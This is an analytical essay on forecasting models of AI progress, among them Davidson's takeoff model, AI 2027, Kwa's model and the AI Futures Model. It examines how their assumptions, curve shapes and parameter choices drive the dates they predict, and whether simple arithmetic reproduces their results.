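The blogger nostalgebraist raised the objection against Bio Anchors, a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra that estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain and arrived at a median date of 2050. In nostalgebraist's view, the report treats its estimate as a calculation that extra detail can only make more precise. But nostalgebraist thinks an estimate about something so poorly understood is really an argument, and readers have to judge it as one. nostalgebraist later criticized the *AI 2027* model on similar grounds, arguing that it gave readers who already doubted a near-term intelligence explosion no reason to believe in one.

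One commenter who agreed wrote that "the assumptions overdetermine the conclusion". On this view, forecasters should stop refining parameter ranges and test the basic ideas, such as whether a software explosion is possible or whether AI could rapidly scale up chip production.

An *AI 2027* forecaster replied that the model did not assume an explosion. Many of its runs had none, and at least a tenth did not reach superintelligence until after 2100. But those runs show only that the forecasters also allowed for less favorable inputs. According to the AI Futures Project, the older model used values of 2.77 and 1.56 at different points for r, the returns to software research. The group had worked r out backward from a guess about how long people alone would need to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. Both values are above 1, so the inputs to the central run already implied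 an explosion.

### A surprise that came from the code

A detailed critique of Davidson's Full Takeoff Model starts by showing that, oddly, making full automation harder can make early automation arrive sooner. Its author raised the training requirement for full automation from 10^36 operations to 10^39, and widened the effective FLOP gap from 10^4 to 10^7 so that automating 20% of tasks stayed exactly as hard. AI then reached 6% automation about two and a half years earlier. In the model, investors start spending much more on AI once it reaches 6% automation.

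The critic found the reason in the code. Davidson's model calculates the compute needed for every level of automation from the same two inputs, by taking the seventh root of the gap and dividing the training requirement by powers of it. These are the resulting requirements, in operations:

| Share of tasks automated | Original inputs | Harder full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |
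| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |

Widening the gap in compute requirements above 20% automation also widens the gap below it, which makes the easiest tasks easier to automate. The requirement for 6% automation falls about tenfold, a reduction equal to two and a half years of growth in effective compute at the model's original rate.

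The same thing happens when both thresholds rise. The critic started from Kokotajlo's inputs and raised the training requirement to 10^33 and the gap to 10^5. This made 20% automation about three times as hard to reach, but AI still reached 6% automation sooner.

Davidson answered that if tasks lie close together above the 20% mark, they probably lie close together below it too. This is a reasonable guess about the world, but few users of the model would have known they were accepting it. It can also fail, because someone might come to think that the hardest tasks need a costly kind of training that easier ones don't, without learning anything about the easiest tasks.

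#### From the model to the world

Davidson argued that even people who reject his model can learn from it that, for a fixed difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff means full automation arrives sooner. The earlier example of two gaps with the same requirement for full automation shows why this holds in the equations. The critic accepts the arithmetic but doubts that the result holds in the real world, where whatever slows takeoff may also change other things.

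Suppose the gap is larger because the harder tasks are awkward to automate. The same obstacles might make AI's work on some research tasks a poorer substitute for human work on others, and might prevent companies from making up for a smaller training run by giving the AI more time to think. The critic entered all three changes, with a gap of 10^7, a ρ for research tasks of −1.25 instead of −0.5, and no trade-off between training and thinking time. Takeoff became slower, and full automation came later. Which way the date moves therefore depends on whether the causes of a slow takeoff also change the other inputs, and a model that lets users set each input separately can't show whether they do.

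Davidson also concluded that takeoff won't last more than ten years unless full automation is very hard. The critic describes a case in which takeoff could last longer even though full automation needs little compute. AI automates the easy tasks, a shortage of good data delays the rest, and disappointed investors pull back. The model has no equation for this process, so the absence of such runs from its results isn't evidence against the critic's scenario.

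#### Tasks that don't exist yet

In the model, AI that can do every cognitive task of 2022 has automated everything. But automation may create new jobs, as it has in the past, and AI may be bad at some of them. Davidson suggested that users who expect this lower ρ and count the new tasks in the training requirement.

The second adjustment is circular, as the critic points out. The number of new tasks depends on how long automation takes, and there may be hardly any if it takes three years but a great many if it takes thirty. To choose the training requirement, the model's main input for calculating when full automation arrives, a user would already need to know roughly when that is. The critic advises anyone who expects many new tasks not to use the model. That seems right for the date of full automation, but less so for the early part of a run, before new tasks have had time to appear.

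### What the modelers reply

A reader of Davidson and Houlden's Forethought paper worried instead that people would mistake its formality for evidence. The paper is about 40 pages long and includes a growth model and a Monte Carlo simulation, but several of its inputs are guesses. The reader noted that the estimate of how much automation would speed up research came partly from asking five employees of AI companies. Someone who only skimmed the paper would probably overestimate how much Davidson and Houlden knew.

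Davidson replied that the simulation is only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it approaches each input from several directions. The simulation helped him understand what his own best guesses implied, and it let readers try theirs. He also disagreed that the paper had no evidence about the size of an explosion. He argued that the returns to software research may already be below 1, which would make an explosion short. Ten years of progress would also mean making AI software about ten billion times more efficient, a larger gain than it has ever made. And readers can check the size of some improvements beyond the brain, such as giving a brain-sized system far more data. Davidson thought the paper had at least as much evidence behind it as the earlier analyses by Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

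He did concede part of the point. He removed the word "exactly" from a description that said the paper forecasts how big an explosion would be, and Forethought's version now includes a warning that guesswork and subjective judgment significantly influence the results.

The two sides were partly talking about different things. Davidson's evidence bears on the inputs, and the simulation's output depends on both that evidence and all the guesses used with it. Another reader argued that the number of factors of ten by which software can still improve before it hits its limits nearly determines the answer. That is largely true of the chance of ten years' progress in one year, since the assumed ceiling rules it out in 40% of draws.

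#### Finding one's own mistakes

The AI Futures Project defends its models mainly as a way to weigh arguments publicly, so that others can see which ones most affect the forecast. Eli Lifland has added that even a flawed model is worth publishing, because critics can then critique it in detail. After titotal did so, the group paid a $500 bounty for the mistakes found.

The best evidence for this defense is a mistake the forecasters made themselves. They had not realized that the *AI 2027* model left out diminishing returns to research, and they corrected this in its successor. If they had forecast by intuition, they would have had no equation to check for the mistake.

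A harsher critic of *AI 2027* suspected that the forecasters had tuned the free parameters until the output matched their intuitions, which would make the model no more informative than a graph drawn by hand. Lifland said he had tried not to do this, but probably had to some extent. He also said the model had changed their minds. His own dates moved earlier and then somewhat later, and Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028 largely because of it. So the forecasters learned from the model what their other beliefs implied. If those beliefs were wrong, the new dates might be no better than the old ones.

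### Can a short formula reproduce the result?

One way to find out what a simulation adds is to try to get the same output without it. This is easiest when the question is whether an explosion happens, because the answer follows from an inequality.

Tadepalli describes efficiency progress as on a "knife-edge", and the simulation found that it was fast enough in 56% of draws. The same figure can be worked out in a minute with a calculator. The natural logarithm of the central ratio, 0.92/0.86, is 0.067, and the assumed ranges give that logarithm a standard deviation of 0.43. This puts the threshold 0.16 standard deviations below the center, which corresponds to 56% in a normal distribution. The study's algebra is more informative, because few people would have guessed the two separate requirements from the equations alone.

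Forethought's two headline results require different conditions if software improves at a constant pace after the initial speed-up, so that neither acceleration nor diminishing returns matter. Three years of AI progress within one year requires a speed-up of at least 6. Ten years of progress within one year requires a speed-up of at least 20 and a ceiling at least ten years of progress away.

| Progress within one year | Constant pace, by hand | Simulation |
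|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 60% | 57% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 10% | 18% |

The first result mostly restates the range chosen for the initial speed-up, so the simulation adds almost nothing to it. For the second result, the shortcut misses nearly half the probability. It leaves out the runs in which progress accelerates for long enough before r falls, and the number of these runs depends on the speed-up, r and the ceiling together.

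The dates a simulation produces can also follow from simple arithmetic. In Kwa's model, the share of AI research that AI has automated depends only on effective compute. Going from 37.5% automation to 99% takes about 2 million times more effective compute, using the middle of Kwa's range for the speed of automation. Software initially improves fivefold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If software kept that pace and compute growth slowed to twofold a year from 2029, automation would reach 99% around the start of 2032.

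Kwa's simulation gives a median date of mid-2032. Leaving out the feedback loop changes that date by about half a year, because the speed-up from automation roughly cancels the slowdown from ideas getting harder to find and from slower growth in staff and compute. The median is therefore close to a plain extrapolation of today's trends. But that extrapolation can't reproduce Kwa's sensitivity analysis, because it leaves out β, one of the two inputs that move the date most.

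### Results that surprised people

The labor share has a surprisingly small effect on the date in Kwa's model. One line explains it, with s for the labor share and n for the combined exponent on labor and compute:

growth of research input = n · [s · (growth of labor) + (1 − s) · (growth of compute)]

If labor and compute grow at the same rate, the labor share s cancels out of the formula, but the formula doesn't show whether the two rates will be similar. Labor includes the effect of automation, which depends on software, which depends on labor, so finding out requires running the model. METR reports in its note on the model that in runs reaching 99% automation around 2034, compute per human or AI coder stays about constant. In the fastest runs it falls sharply, so the labor share should matter most there.

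The runs also showed that growth in compute raises research output more than growth in labor does, even with automation counted as labor. This fits poorly with the idea of AI taking over AI research. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, labor accounts for only about 30% of the growth in research input while staff numbers are still doubling every year.

#### How compute rescues a stalled explosion

In many runs of the December 2025 AI Futures Model, growing compute leads to superintelligence quickly even when research taste alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project therefore described the model as less "binary" than its predecessor, with fewer very fast or very slow takeoffs.

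The median inputs were m = 0.248 for how quickly taste improves and β = 0.315 for ideas getting harder to find. If C is compute, S is software efficiency and the number of experiments stays the same, then

growth rate of S ∝ C^0.248 · S^(−0.067)

The exponent on S is negative, so software progress slows on fixed compute, but only a little. After ten doublings of software, a thousandfold improvement, the pace is still 63% of what it was. About 20% more compute for each doubling of software cancels the slowdown. If compute doubles every year, software growth approaches 3.7 doublings a year, not counting the extra experiments that the compute would also allow.

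An intelligence explosion that narrowly fails on fixed compute therefore needs only a little more compute to succeed, and companies are already buying far more than that. Estimating how many simulations finish within three years would require running the full model, because the number depends on where AI starts and how far away superintelligence is. The group based its explanation on what it called a shallow investigation, so other features of the model may also contribute.

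A surprising output is worth tracing to its cause, which may be a modeling convenience or an assumption about the world. The early wake-up in Davidson's model came from a convenient way of filling in a curve. The results about labor and compute came from the assumption that companies will keep buying more chips, which the modelers would defend but readers can dispute.

### Does the result survive a different equation?

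The critic of Davidson's model also rewrote the curve so that the requirements below 20% automation are fixed fractions of the 20% requirement. Changes to the hardest tasks therefore no longer affect the easiest ones. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, the two versions are nearly identical. The table compares them when a user keeps 20% automation at 10^32 operations and changes only the difficulty of full automation.

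| Change | Output | Original curve | Rewritten curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation 1,000 times harder | 6% automation | 2.5 years earlier | no change |
| | Length of takeoff | 8.6 years | 11 years |
| Full automation barely harder than 20% | 6% automation | 3 years later | no change |
| | Full automation | Just over 1 year earlier | 3.4 years earlier |
| | Length of takeoff | About 9 months | About 10 months |

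The length of a very short takeoff holds up when one curve is swapped for the other, but the dates don't. A user who trusts neither curve can still believe that a small gap means a takeoff of less than a year. The test takes little work when the code is public, and a user can learn from it which of a model's outputs to quote.

Choosing a different curve for the time horizon could move the Automated Coder milestone from 2028 to 2049. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project found that three versions of its model, based on coding uplift, revenue and the time horizon, agreed. This was a fair test of how the group sets that milestone, but it didn't test the model's law of progress or its compute projections, because all three versions shared them.

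### Do different models agree?

Kwa built his smaller model by simplifying the AI Futures Model, and concluded that the larger model's results are "fairly robust to simplifications". The main differences are these:

| | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of software progress | Worked out from the time horizon | Entered directly |
| Most AI can automate | All coding tasks | Approaches 100% but never reaches it |
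| Tasks AI has just learned | Somewhat faster than people at first | Never hold research back |
| Research taste | A separate skill with about six inputs | Left out |

Kwa says that only one of his changes, setting ρ = 0 between labor and compute, brings the date forward. Assuming that automated tasks never hold research back should also bring it forward. The other changes mostly delay it. Even so, research output in most runs is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035, and software is at least a thousand times as efficient. Kwa doubts that any reasonable model would put superhuman AI researchers later than 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

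Kwa's model still gives a date in the early 2030s without superhuman research taste, an accelerating time horizon or AI automating every last task, so such a date doesn't depend on them. The comparison can't test the assumptions that Kwa kept. Both models use the same law of progress, and Kwa's compute projection after 2030 approximates the one in the AI Futures Model. Kwa's definition of a wall also includes slower growth in compute and staff, so his "unless" covers an assumption that both models share. The milestones differ as well, since automating 99% of AI research is harder in some ways than automating all coding, and easier in others.

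A more independent check uses no model of research and shares no equations with the other two methods, although it too assumes that a current trend will last. The AI Futures Project extrapolated the revenue of frontier AI companies, which was about $20 billion at the end of 2025 and growing 4.1-fold a year. On that trend, revenue reaches $100 trillion, most of today's world economy, around the end of 2031. The $100 trillion threshold is arbitrary but matters little, since revenue would reach $20 trillion only about 14 months sooner. The growth rate matters more. If revenue tripled each year instead, the date would move to 2033.

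The two models gave similar dates, but neither predicted that AI would be speeding up progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold by October 2026. Kwa's model, run forward from January 2026 with mid-range inputs, gives a research speed-up of about 1.2 for that month. With every relevant input at its most favorable extreme, it gives about 1.75. The models agreed partly because both started from similar guesses about how much AI was already helping.

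Kwa wanted to test his model on data from before 2026 but thought this was probably impossible, because AI automated so little research before 2025. The 1.7 speed-up makes a forward test possible. If Kwa's inputs are reset to match it, the model's speed-up six months later should be between about 1.9 and 2.2, depending on how quickly capability turns into automation. If the gain above 1 instead keeps doubling every 3.3 months, the pace implied by the AI Futures Project's figures for May and November, the speed-up should be about 3.5. METR's range for its latest estimate is wide, but a second assessment of the same company in spring 2027, made with the same methods, could probably show which forecast is closer.
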